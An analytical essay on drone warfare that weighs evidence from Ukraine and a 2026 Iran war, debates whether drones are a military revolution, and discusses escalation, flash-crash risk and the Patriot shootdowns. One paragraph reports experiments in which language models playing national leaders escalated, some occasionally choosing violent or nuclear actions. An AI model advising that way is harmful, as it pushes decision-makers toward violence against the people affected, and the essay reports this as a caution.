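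Crewed aircraft did most of the heavy bombing. In the shorter war of June 2025, seven crewed American B-2 bombers had dropped fourteen bombs on Iranian nuclear sites buried underground. Each bomb weighed about 13,600 kilograms, and no drone in service could have carried one. Israel's crewed fighters had first destroyed many of Iran's air defences, which allowed slower aircraft, including drones, to hunt for missile launchers.

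The United States lost more Reapers than crewed aircraft in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's count. The totals don't show how many of those Reapers were flying missions that crewed aircraft would otherwise have flown.

There is less evidence from this war than from Ukraine. The governments involved have released totals of what they fired and shot down, but they could easily have exaggerated these figures, which are hard to check. There is no public archive of filmed hits comparable to Ukraine's.

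### How far the evidence travels

The lessons of the war in Ukraine apply far better to Taiwan's army than to a navy trying to reach the island from Guam, partly because of distance. An FPV drone on a 25-kilometre cable could not cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but defenders on Taiwan's beaches could use the same drone against landing craft much as Ukrainians use it against trucks.

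Longer-range drones could cover the distance, since Ukraine has tested some beyond 3,000 kilometres, but ships, unlike refineries, can move during the flight. A drone flying at 185 kilometres an hour would take about eight hours to travel 1,500 kilometres, and a ship steaming at 25 knots would move some 375 kilometres in that time. Someone would have to keep correcting the drone's course by satellite, or let it find and identify the ship by itself. A Pacific war might therefore create more pressure for machine selection of targets than the war in Ukraine has, especially if each side attacked the other's satellites.

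Air power is the other large difference. Russian and Ukrainian drone crews work from cellars a few kilometres from the enemy, and factories assemble drones in ordinary buildings across both countries. A strong air force able to fly overhead would attack those places constantly. China and the United States both have such air forces, though each also has the missiles to keep the other's at a distance, and nobody knows which would prevail. Molloy's interviewees warned against applying lessons about drones to another battlefield without adjusting them. Several lessons seem general: small drones make it hard to hide, cheap ones exhaust expensive defences, and any single technical advantage is short-lived.

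### Battlefield data as an export

In March 2026 Ukraine opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI models. According to Dasdan, the defence ministry's stated aim was to make drones and other weapons more autonomous in its competition with Russia, and the defence minister said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle".

Ukraine's battlefield data could be very valuable, because peacetime armies have few pictures of the cluttered scenes in which target recognition software makes mistakes. Ukraine has years of such pictures, taken in every season, and for many of them it knows what the object turned out to be. The video that a unit submits to earn points for a hit could also serve as a labelled example. Partners get training material they could not produce at home, and Ukraine hopes to get better software in return. The technology may also spread beyond Ukraine,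 since a company that has trained a drone to find Russian vehicles can sell a similar one to an army preparing for a different war.

Weapon designs also spread between countries. In 2026 the United States attacked Iran with LUCAS, a drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed. Russia builds hundreds of its own version of the Shahed every day and has improved it through use against Ukrainian air defences. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange military knowledge. They judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up competition in military AI by demonstrating and spreading new weapons.

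China is both learning from the war and supplying it. Both sides have bought Chinese fibre-optic cable, and Molloy finds that Ukrainian drone makers still depend almost entirely on China for some motors, magnets and processors. American and Taiwanese planners who want millions of drones would have to find those parts elsewhere.

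## Is it a revolution?

Almost everyone now accepts that drones are important, but people disagree over whether Ukraine and Russia have found a way of fighting that makes older methods ineffective or have adapted to new weapons as armies always do. The best-known sceptical studies date from before drones caused most of the casualties, and some of their evidence no longer holds.

### The case for

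Accurate weapons used to be expensive, so rich militaries bought few of them and relied on accuracy instead of numbers. In late 2024, after leaving the Pentagon, Michael Horowitz argued in "Battles of Precise Mass" (Foreign Affairs, *World of War*) that cheap commercial electronics and better software have ended this trade-off. Even poor states and armed groups can now afford accurate weapons in very large numbers, which he calls "precise mass". In CFR's *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, he said that recent wars "definitively show" a change in the character of warfare.

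The United States could buy 57 LUCAS drones for about the price of one Tomahawk missile. Even if only four or five got past air defences, they could each hit a different radar, whereas the Tomahawk could hit only one.

Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted in *America Isn’t Ready for the Wars of the Future* (2024) that increasingly autonomous weapons and algorithms would dominate future wars. They thought ground robots would probably lead the first phase of any war. Their evidence was largely about cost. Ten $500 drones could immobilise a $10 million tank, and Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 cost at most $100 million to launch and more than $2 billion to stop. They wanted the Pentagon to sign shorter contracts, buy more from start-ups, and give more independence to small, mobile units equipped with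 drones, perhaps on the model of special forces.

They also claimed, as summarised in NHPR's *Why the U.S. isn't ready for wars of the future* (2024), that technology had changed war more in a few years than in the decades that introduced aircraft, radio and mechanisation. That is hard to believe, since those decades produced the panzer division and the aircraft carrier. Their forecast about ground robots has also done badly so far. The United States and Israel opened the 2026 war with Iran with crewed aircraft, although one war against a weak air force isn't much of a test.

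Schmidt has money at stake. The article discloses that he invests in defence technology, and The Insider's *General AI* reports that he founded Perennial Autonomy, a company active in Ukraine. Some sceptics have commercial interests too, including the head of Rheinmetall, a German maker of tanks and shells, who dismissed Ukraine's drone innovations in March 2026.

Others have since made the case in stronger terms. In November 2025 Tsiporah Fried of the Hudson Institute compared drone swarms to blitzkrieg. Two months later Baluyevsky and Pukhov (2026) wrote in *The Digital War Is the New Reality* that no expert would deny the "drone revolution", although several experts do deny it. Yuri Baluyevsky is a former chief of Russia's General Staff, a post Marshal Ogarkov held before him.

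Andriy Zagorodnyuk, Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020, makes the most careful argument in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2026), which shares its title with Brose's essay. He argues that a revolution happens when an established doctrine stops producing the results commanders expect, and that new technology alone isn't enough. Railways and the telegraph changed how armies moved and communicated, but he thinks they left the basic logic of battle unchanged.

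Zagorodnyuk has in mind the Western doctrine of winning control of the air with crewed aircraft and then moving ground forces underneath. He argues that the air has split into layers. Jets can control the high altitudes while thousands of drones keep watching and attacking from a few hundred metres up, so the soldiers below get much less protection than they used to. He adds that this revolution, unlike earlier ones, favours the defender, at least for now.

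The argument is specific enough to test, but neither recent war has been a proper test. In Ukraine, neither side controls the sky over the front. In the war with Iran, drones got through to American bases despite the superiority of American and Israeli jets. That supports Zagorodnyuk's point about layers, but it doesn't show that drones can stop an advancing army.

He concedes that Ukraine still depends on artillery and armour, that autonomous weapons often disappoint, and that people rarely recognise a revolution while it is under way.

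### Hiding and finding

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) makes the main scholarly case against a revolution. Since the 1960s, they argue, radar and guided missiles have made the air so deadly that survival depends on not being seen. Aircraft fly low, jam radars and send decoys ahead, while air defence crews move around and try to spot the intruder first. Drones have to evade the same defences as crewed jets, and slow drones with no defences of their own are bad at it.

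"Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War" examines the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, where drones were prominent but the quality of air defences and troops varied. If drones were revolutionary, they should have helped attackers get past air defences, helped weak states against strong ones, and made close combat unnecessary. The paper finds none of these effects.

In Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijan's drones did well early on against old air defences and Armenian troops who moved in the open by day. They lost some of their advantage once Armenia fielded newer missiles and jammers, but these were too few and came too late. Azerbaijan was also the stronger side. The two countries had spent about the same on defence in 2000, but by 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion to Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey was helping it with skilled troops and jamming equipment. At Shusha, about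 400 Azerbaijani special forces fought some 2,000 Armenians in the streets, in fog that kept the drones out of the battle.

The study covers drones with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, and for those it has held up well. The United States has since lost about a quarter of its Reapers in the war with Iran. A Ukrainian pilot quoted by Lawfare put the chance of Russia shooting down a Gray Eagle, a similar American drone, at 90 percent. In 2023 Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues repeated in *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* that such drones were "an evolution, not a revolution", but again did not extend the argument to small ones.

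FPV drones weaken the theory because they don't have to stay hidden. A defender who spots ten of them may have time to stop six, and the attacker can accept that loss. The contest between hiding and finding continues, with jammers, listening posts and interceptor drones, but being found now matters much less for drones and more for soldiers on the ground. Ukraine's use of drones to make up for shortages of shells, infantry and warships is also partial evidence against the finding that drones don't help the weaker side. But like Azerbaijan, Ukraine had a great deal of foreign help, and Russia soon had millions of drones as well.

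### Tank losses since 1918

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, compares the results of battles rather than the weapons used in them. If technology had transformed war, he reasons, losses and ground gained should look very different from those of the world wars. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn’t revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), he finds no such difference in Ukraine.

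| Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those at the start |
|---|---|
| Britain at Amiens, four days in 1918 | 98% |
| Germany, 1943 | 113% |
| Soviet Union, 1943 | 109% |
| Germany, 1944 | 122% |
| Russia and Ukraine, the first year and a half of the war | More than half each |

The figures can exceed 100 percent because factories kept replacing the losses. Biddle points out that few people called the tank obsolete in 1918 or 1943, and asks why they should do so now.

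He makes a similar comparison for artillery. In the First World War, a hundred shells caused about two casualties, and in the Second about three. Assuming that Ukrainian artillery caused 85 percent of Russian casualties, he puts the figure for Ukraine at about eight, even with drones finding the targets. He regards this as a steady rise over a century, not a sudden jump. In his explanation, armies adapt by spreading out, taking cover and hiding, which cancels much of what a new weapon could do in theory.

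The 85 percent assumption no longer holds. If drones cause 70 percent of casualties, artillery can cause at most 30 percent. With the same number of shells and the same total casualties, Biddle's figure would fall from eight to just under three, back to the level of the Second World War. His measure would then show no change since that war, even though drones had replaced artillery as the main cause of casualties.

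A rough calculation for drones gives Biddle some support, though. Ukraine reported nearly 357,000 unmanned combat missions in April 2026, and its drones kill or severely wound about 30,000 Russians in an average month. That is a little over eight casualties per hundred missions, about the same as his figure for shells. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, since his includes lighter wounds, but a drone mission doesn't seem to be much deadlier than a shell was in 2023. However, a crew can now get this result with a few kilograms of explosive instead of a shell weighing more than forty kilograms.

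Tank losses have also become harder to interpret because they don't show whether tanks are still doing their job. The British lost nearly all their tanks at Amiens, but those tanks helped break the German line. A Ukrainian tank that spends the month hidden under a net may survive, but it isn't doing what commanders bought it to do. Biddle would count hiding the tank as adaptation. Someone using the definition of a revolution in military affairs could reply that if armies adapt by giving up armoured assaults, the old way of fighting has become ineffective. Much of the disagreement is about whether to treat such changes as adaptation or as evidence of a revolution, which loss rates can't settle.

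The evidence from territorial gains is mixed. Biddle, quoted in Hungarian Conservative's *How the Lessons of the War in Ukraine Are Reshaping Future Battlefields*, saw both successful attacks and successful defences, and no "pattern of consistent offensive frustration". The large advances of 2022 came before small drones dominated the front. But in August 2024 Ukraine surprised Russia in the Kursk region and claimed to have taken about 1,000 square kilometres in a week, so a well-prepared attack on a thinly held border could still succeed. Russia's main offensives have been far slower since then.

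In August 2024 Biddle also argued that letting Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russia was unlikely to change the course of the war (Saltzman Institute, *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*). Ukraine has since built its own long-range weapons in far larger numbers. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) credits drones at all ranges with changing the war's momentum. But an analyst in RUSI's *How AI drones are changing the war in Ukraine* attributes Ukraine's improvement much more to using drones, infantry and artillery together. That assessment fits rather well with Biddle's long-held view that how armies use technology matters more than the technology itself.

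### Evolution at CNAS

*Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), by Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), covers the war in Ukraine up to August 2023. Pettyjohn drew on published reports, social media videos, and confidential interviews with officials and experts, but did no fieldwork there. Almost every video showed a hit, so she used the videos as evidence of how the two sides used drones, but not how often the drones succeeded.

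Pettyjohn concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield without causing a revolution. People still flew most of them, few were part of a wider network, and they were so small that their effects stayed local. Each side also copied the other too quickly for either to gain a decisive edge. Drones mattered more for finding artillery targets than for their own strikes, and even large numbers of small drones couldn't match an artillery barrage. But she wrote that more autonomous and better connected drones might eventually "truly revolutionize warfare".

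The point about human pilots still mostly holds, but the one about networks is weaker now. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield software, combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and soldiers, and Zagorodnyuk writes that the time between spotting a target and striking it has fallen to minutes or even seconds. The effects are also less local, because Ukraine now has "mid-strike" drones that hit depots, command posts and air defences 30 to 300 kilometres behind the front. Although a shell still makes a bigger explosion than an FPV drone, drones now cause more casualties than artillery.

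Pettyjohn's own view has partly changed. In an interview about a year later for The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A*, she said small drones had "profoundly transformed close combat", but only within about 20 kilometres. She still thought they complemented other weapons rather than replacing them. In *Foreign Affairs* in March 2025, she warned that most drones lack the range for a war between the United States and China, and that cheap ones couldn't get through the air defences.

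Estimates of how many vehicles drones destroy vary widely. Milley and Schmidt wrote in 2024 that FPV drones had destroyed more than two-thirds of the Russian tanks Ukraine had recently taken out. Layton Mandle's *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* cites reports that FPV drones destroy only 10 to 15 percent of vehicles, usually after a mine or missile has already stopped them. Some of the gap exists because the estimates cover different dates and kinds of vehicle. The rest probably comes from how kills are credited. If a mine breaks a tank's track and an FPV drone burns the tank out an hour later, the mine did the harder part, but the drone may get the credit because there is video of its strike.

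### Bad infantry

In more recent arguments, sceptics accept that drones dominate the front and ask why. In War on the Rocks, writers revising some of their earlier views quote the historian Jeremy Black's remark that "the age of cavalry was really the age of bad infantry". On this account, cavalry dominated medieval battlefields because the Roman state that had trained disciplined infantry was gone. Drones may similarly dominate in Ukraine because neither army controls the air and Ukraine was short of shells and soldiers.

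Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at RUSI, argues in the institute's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* that Western armies should not copy Ukraine's over-reliance on drones, which has caused it serious problems. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drones buzz on* (2025) quotes him as writing that guided anti-tank missiles and artillery stop vehicles more reliably than FPV drones do. His later article, *America’s Drone Delusion* (2025), explains why the lessons of Ukraine don't apply to a war with China.

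Zagorodnyuk accepts that necessity drove Ukraine to drones but denies that this limits their value. He has a point, because a poor army's invention can still defeat a rich army. Bronk's argument is more useful as advice on what NATO should buy than as evidence about the threats it would face, since a Western army with plenty of jets and shells would still encounter Russian drones.

### Testing the four elements

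Krepinevich required new technology, systems built from it, new ways of operating and new organisations.

Ukraine and Russia both have drone technology, and so does almost anyone who can buy consumer electronics, except for software that can reliably choose targets for itself. Mandle, like Pettyjohn, thinks greater autonomy is what could make drones revolutionary.

The two armies also meet the test for systems, since each fields millions of drones a year. The United States doesn't meet it yet, because most of the drones Hegseth wants exist only in budget requests. It is unclear whether China meets it.

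The evidence on operations is divided. Defenders have an effective new method in the kill zone, and Ukraine's uncrewed boats did something comparable in the Black Sea. Attackers have no equivalent. Russia's small infantry groups gain ground slowly and with terrible casualties. *Achieving Breakthrough* (Dougherty 2026) compares the situation with 1914, when armies designed to move were digging in within months. Krepinevich would probably compare it with Cambrai, where tanks were used before there was a doctrine for using them.

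Both armies have changed their organisation a great deal. Each has created a separate branch for unmanned systems, and many Ukrainian brigades run workshops that repair and modify their own drones. One unit told Pettyjohn that it ordered drones no more than a week before a mission, because older ones would need changes to be useful. To Mandle, bringing drone units under central control suggests that their early independence was a temporary fix, but a permanent branch with its own commanders and recruits looks more like Krepinevich's panzer division than a return to the old army. The planned American command would be a step in the same direction. NATO's European members seem to be further behind. Zagorodnyuk writes that regional exercises and war games in 2025 revealed a "shocking lack of preparedness" for this kind of attack.

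Krepinevich also expected a revolution to increase military effectiveness perhaps tenfold or more. Zagorodnyuk reports that drone units make up 20 percent of Ukraine's force and cause over 80 percent of enemy casualties. By those figures, the average member of a drone unit causes about sixteen times as many casualties as the average soldier elsewhere. This overstates the drones' advantage, because the other 80 percent of the force includes medics, drivers and the infantry holding the trenches that the Russians are trying to reach. Causing casualties also isn't the same as winning. Germany's new methods beat France in six weeks, while Ukraine and Russia have been fighting for almost five years.

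That long stalemate doesn't rule out a revolution. France lost quickly because only its enemy had the new methods of the day, whereas Ukraine and Russia learned today's methods at the same time. An army that had not learned them might fare much worse against either country, but no such battle has been fought yet.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Krepinevich counted ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century, five of them after 1790, or about one every forty years. On that crude basis, the chance of one starting in any given decade is roughly one in four. Revolutions are announced more often than they occur. According to the Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?*, Biddle listed six inventions in 2004 that had led people to expect too much too soon: dynamite, the machine gun, the naval torpedo, the aeroplane, strategic bombing and the atom bomb. Krepinevich counts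 nuclear weapons as a revolution, so experts can disagree about a case even after half a century.

The forecasts of the 1990s are the closest precedent. Admiral William Owens, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that American forces would soon be able to see almost everything of military importance in an area 200 miles on each side, in any weather. Operation Anaconda, in Afghanistan in March 2002, was an early test of these forecasts. American forces searched a small valley beforehand with every available sensor, but Biddle later found that they had located fewer than half of the al-Qaeda positions before soldiers ran into them.

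Donald Rumsfeld, who became defense secretary in 2001, built his "transformation" of the military on the same ideas, expecting networks and precision to let smaller, faster forces replace large, slow ones. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a fairly small force took Baghdad in three weeks, which seemed to prove him right. Even then, American forces had incomplete intelligence about the enemy. At a bridge over the Euphrates, a battalion had almost no warning before it had to fight off thousands of Iraqi troops. The larger failure came after the invasion. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had told Congress that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Rumsfeld rejected the estimate, and insurgents with roadside bombs then fought the most advanced army in the world for years. In 2007 President Bush sent about 30,000 more troops.

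The technology performed roughly as Rumsfeld expected against tanks in a desert, but he was wrong about the war because the technology couldn't identify an insurgent in a crowd or police a city. Forecasts about drones could go wrong in the same way. Drones plainly work against soldiers crossing a field in Donetsk, but that is little evidence that they could help govern a captured town or find ships in the Pacific.

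Zagorodnyuk's account suggests that some of the old forecasts were right but early. He writes that the Pentagon never fully built the networked force it imagined in the 1990s, but that Ukrainian volunteers and engineers began adapting the idea in 2014, and Delta grew out of their work. He describes the result as "near-perfect visibility", which is close to what Owens promised. Ukraine's surprise attack on Kursk is a good reason to doubt that the visibility is near-perfect.

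This record is a reason for caution, though the evidence is better this time. The optimists of the 1990s reasoned from a quick victory over Iraq, a weak opponent that could not copy American weapons. Today's evidence comes from years of fighting between two large armies that have each tried many ways to defeat the other's drones.

### Three claims in one word

People who call drones a revolution may mean that armies can't do without them, that crewed platforms are obsolete, or that the balance of power will shift. They often cite evidence for one of these claims as if it supported all three.

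The war in Ukraine leaves little doubt that armies need drones. Without them, a brigade could hardly find its targets or detect an assault before the enemy arrived.

A weapon becomes obsolete when something else does its job better, so crewed platforms aren't obsolete merely because they have become easier to destroy. Infantry have been highly vulnerable since 1914, yet every army still has them. Tanks in Ukraine lost much of their role once drones dominated a static front, but Melcher (2026) said in a February speech that American-made Abrams tanks had begun to matter again when the fighting became more mobile. He thought the change was probably due to Russia losing access to Starlink. Armoured vehicles are also being adapted, with steel mesh, jammers and systems that shoot down incoming drones, according to the Hoover Institution. A drone that can destroy a tank still can't carry eight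 soldiers across a field or do the work of a heavy bomber.

It also does not follow that power will shift between countries, because that depends on who gains more. By 1918 no army could do without machine guns, but all the great powers had them. HMS *Dreadnought* made earlier battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than any other country, so it had the most to lose from the ship it introduced. The United States, with the world's most expensive crewed forces, could be in a similar position if drones ever make them obsolete.

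Power could also shift while crewed platforms remain useful. Drones could benefit China just by making it riskier to bring aircraft carriers near Taiwan, even if carriers don't become obsolete. CNAS (2024) judged that drones alone would not win a war over Taiwan, but that China's large fleet of them could give it an edge. But Taiwan would be the defender, and at short range defenders have so far gained the most from small drones. Which effect would matter more depends on how many drones each side could get to the fight and keep supplied, which can't be inferred from the war in Ukraine.

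## What dangers does the competition create?

Governments that can send machines instead of crews may be quicker to use force, and weapons that choose their own targets could turn a crisis into a war before anyone decides to fight. A government in a hurry may field weapons that don't work properly. Many of these weapons are cheap, so small states and armed groups will get them too.

### Would leaders fight more often?

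Leaders who send soldiers or pilots into danger risk having them killed or captured and angering voters. Drones remove most of that risk, so leaders might use them in disputes over which they would not risk a pilot's life. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force by making it look less risky.

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent even if they obeyed basic military ethics and killed no more civilians than soldiers do. Their reason is that deaths among a country's own soldiers are what makes endless war politically impossible. Strong rivals would get into more low-intensity conflicts, any of which could escalate. A strong country attacking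 a weak one would face less opposition at home, and the weak one, with few enemy soldiers to attack, might turn to terrorism or assassination. If drones halved the deaths in an average war but tripled the number of wars, total deaths would rise by half.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue mostly from theory and history, but there is some direct evidence. The United States carried out hundreds of drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 without sending an army there. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, cites studies finding that American presidents, security officials and voters are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. He also cites research suggesting that the public cares more about a war's aims and chances of success than about casualties.

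A government willing to launch a drone strike is also not necessarily willing to start a major war. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 with well over 100,000 soldiers, and the United States and Israel opened the 2026 war with Iran with crewed aircraft. The argument that unmanned weapons make it easier to start wars is therefore much stronger for small strikes than for invasions. It also has little to do with autonomy, since a remotely operated drone protects the pilot as well as an autonomous one does.

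### Seven teams and a downed aircraft

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied how countries respond when their drones are shot down. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases suggest that losing a drone provokes less retaliation than losing a crewed aircraft, but one pair of incidents can't rule out other explanations.

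To test the idea, Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience and assigned them at random to seven teams. Each team played American military planners with 30 minutes to recommend a response to the same incident. Katunia, a fictional country, had shot down an unarmed American surveillance plane over a neighbouring American ally, and the wreckage had landed in Katunia. Four teams learned that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died.

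| Recommendation | Teams that lost a drone (of 4) | Teams that lost a crew (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Military operation to recover remains or wreckage | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Diplomacy, threats or shows of force instead of strikes | 4 | 0 |

Members of the drone teams joked, for example about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator". An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

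If the crew made no difference and three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes anyway, the chance that all three would be assigned the crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg does not rely on such calculations because there were only seven games. The aircraft also differed in price, about $4 million for the Predator and $17 million for the MC-12, but the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about its crew and never mentioned money.

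He then surveyed 158 American officers, who chose among five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when rescuers had saved the pilot. Neither experiment included an opponent who could retaliate, or politicians, who might feel more public pressure.

Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*. If drones doubled the number of armed incidents, the risk of war would fall only if each incident became less than half as likely to escalate. His war games suggest that the chance of escalation falls, but they can't show by how much.

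Restraint can also invite more attacks. In another war game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders were more likely to shoot down a rival's drones when they expected no retaliation. Michael Carl Haas warns in The National Interest that an attacker might misjudge how much it can get away with and start a war by mistake. One of the drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, which suggests that a government that tolerates the loss of one drone may still respond with force to repeated losses.

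### Crises at machine speed

After losing a drone, leaders still have time to decide what to do, but they may not if both sides' weapons can respond by themselves.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a hypothetical crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms of autonomous weapons close together. A swarm that waits for human permission to fire might be destroyed first, so each side lets its software react within a split second. One swarm's software misidentifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame, and the swarm fires. The other fires back, and the two countries may be at war although nobody chose it. Neither country can test beforehand how the swarms would interact, because the test would require its enemy's software.

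Their main comparison is with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices plunged within minutes as high-speed trading programs reacted to one another, then recovered most of their losses almost as quickly. An automatic five-second pause on a Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall.

Altmann and Sauer also mention two booksellers whose pricing programs drove the price of a biology textbook on Amazon to $23.7 million in 2011. One program priced the book just below the other seller's price, while the other priced it about 27 percent above the first's. Each rule worked well enough alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27 percent every round. An arms race in Richardson's model can grow without limit for the same reason, when the two sides' reactions to each other outweigh whatever restrains them.

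The stock market comparison understates the danger in one respect. Exchanges can halt trading for everyone and cancel the worst trades afterwards, as they did in 2010, but no authority can stop the fighting between two states at war and undo the damage. CNAS (2018) also notes that battlefields have no circuit breakers.

The comparison with trading programs exaggerates the danger in other respects. A trading program can sell again within milliseconds, whereas a drone has to reach its target and eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition. Two swarms a few kilometres apart could destroy each other in minutes, but slow long-range drones take hours to reach their targets. Leaders could use those hours to talk, as long as they can still call the weapons back.

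Haas doubts that governments could always stop their autonomous aircraft. An aircraft deep inside enemy air defences might be out of contact for twelve hours or more, and could go on attacking after both governments had agreed to stop. Submarines already create a similar problem, though not over the enemy's homeland. Haas also worries that the aircraft could destroy nuclear missile launchers by mistake, because China's DF-21 missile has both nuclear and conventional versions. China could then think that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

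### The reward for striking first

Swarms could also tempt a government to start a war deliberately. Altmann and Sauer argue that attacking first would be attractive because swarms would be cheap, put no crews at risk and be hard to defend against.

Lanchester's square law gives a rough idea of how large the advantage of striking first could be. Two equal swarms of 100 drones each would fight to a draw. If one side first destroyed 20 of the other's drones on the ground, its 100 would defeat the remaining 80 and have 60 left, because 100² − 80² = 60². This assumes that all the drones can fight at once and that the attacker loses no drones in the first strike. A defender can make a first strike less tempting by scattering its drones across many sites, which is easier with small drones than with fighter jets.

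Haas is less sure that autonomy itself creates this temptation. Autonomous weapons at their bases give an enemy no more reason to strike than crewed weapons with the same abilities would. But if autonomous weapons become much harder to stop once activated, each side would want to destroy the other's weapons early and activate its own first. However, leaders who know they might lose control of a crisis may behave more carefully. Deterrence theorists made a similar argument about nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

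### Less time to decide, or more?

Horowitz's "When Speed Kills" (2019) examines the greater speed of autonomous weapons and the reduced human control over them, according to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) warns that a government afraid of losing a conventional war within hours might let local commanders launch nuclear weapons, or plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report an attack.

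That would be dangerous because sensors make mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors so. Software that replaced an officer like him would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there have been hardly any real ones. If the software only advised the officer, it might still make him less likely to trust his own judgment.

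Fast software could also give leaders more time. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) acknowledges that autonomous systems might make nuclear escalation less likely in this way. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and software confirms its launch in one minute instead of five, a president has four more minutes to think. The view that such systems could reduce the risk of escalation is very much a minority one, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (Texas National Security Review, 2026).

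Horowitz argues that the outcome depends mainly on whether a country trusts its nuclear weapons to survive an attack. A country that does has little reason to take risks with automation. Drones could weaken that trust by following the trucks that carry nuclear missiles, or by helping to track submarines. But a truck could still escape after being found, because at 40 kilometres an hour it would travel about 13 kilometres in the 20 minutes a strike might take to arrive. Tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors, and radio works badly under water. The danger is probably greatest for countries with small nuclear forces that already fear a first strike.

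Armed forces might also ask AI for advice in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models, including GPT-4, played the leaders of rival countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A later study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models. All of these models are now out of date, but the experiments are a reason to be careful with AI advisers. They provide little evidence about autonomous weapons, because playing a president in a written scenario is a very different task from steering a drone.

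### The Patriot shootdowns

A government may cut testing to keep pace with a rival, as formal models of such races predict. Any fault it misses will be in every copy of the weapon, and the operators may trust the machine too much to notice the fault.

The best-known case of misplaced trust involves the American Patriot, which shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile diving towards the battery's radar, and the battery did not receive the signal that should have identified the jet as friendly. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the jet. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had taught them too little about recognising false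 alarms.

Soon afterwards, an American F-16's instruments warned its pilot of a threat, and he fired at a Patriot radar and destroyed it. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, so the two fatal shootdowns amount to roughly one per 20,000 sorties. At that rate, a trial with 1,000 flights would have had only about a 5 percent chance of producing at least one shootdown. Such a rare error still matters for weapons used in very large numbers, because a million encounters at the same rate would produce about 50 shootdowns. Testers had seen the Patriot misclassify aircraft before the war, but the Army had not fixed the problem.

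The Patriot is much weaker evidence that rivalry makes militaries rush, because it had been in service for almost twenty years. The US Navy's drone boats are better evidence, since the Pentagon wanted them quickly and had China in mind. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters reported that software failures and human error contributed to both accidents. Tests are meant to find such faults, but the Navy was already buying boats of this kind in quantity.

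Horowitz thinks many warnings about AI underestimate how much armed forces want their weapons to work. One of the main reasons the American military has been slow to adopt AI is that it is hard to test properly. He expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and too little once they have seen it fail. Training can help, especially if operators practise with systems that sometimes make mistakes.

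### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that such weapons could tell soldiers from civilians better than people do. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, summarise the supporters' argument that a machine feels no fear or anger and can wait before returning fire because it has no life of its own to protect. Critics reply that no machine can yet reliably tell civilians from fighters.

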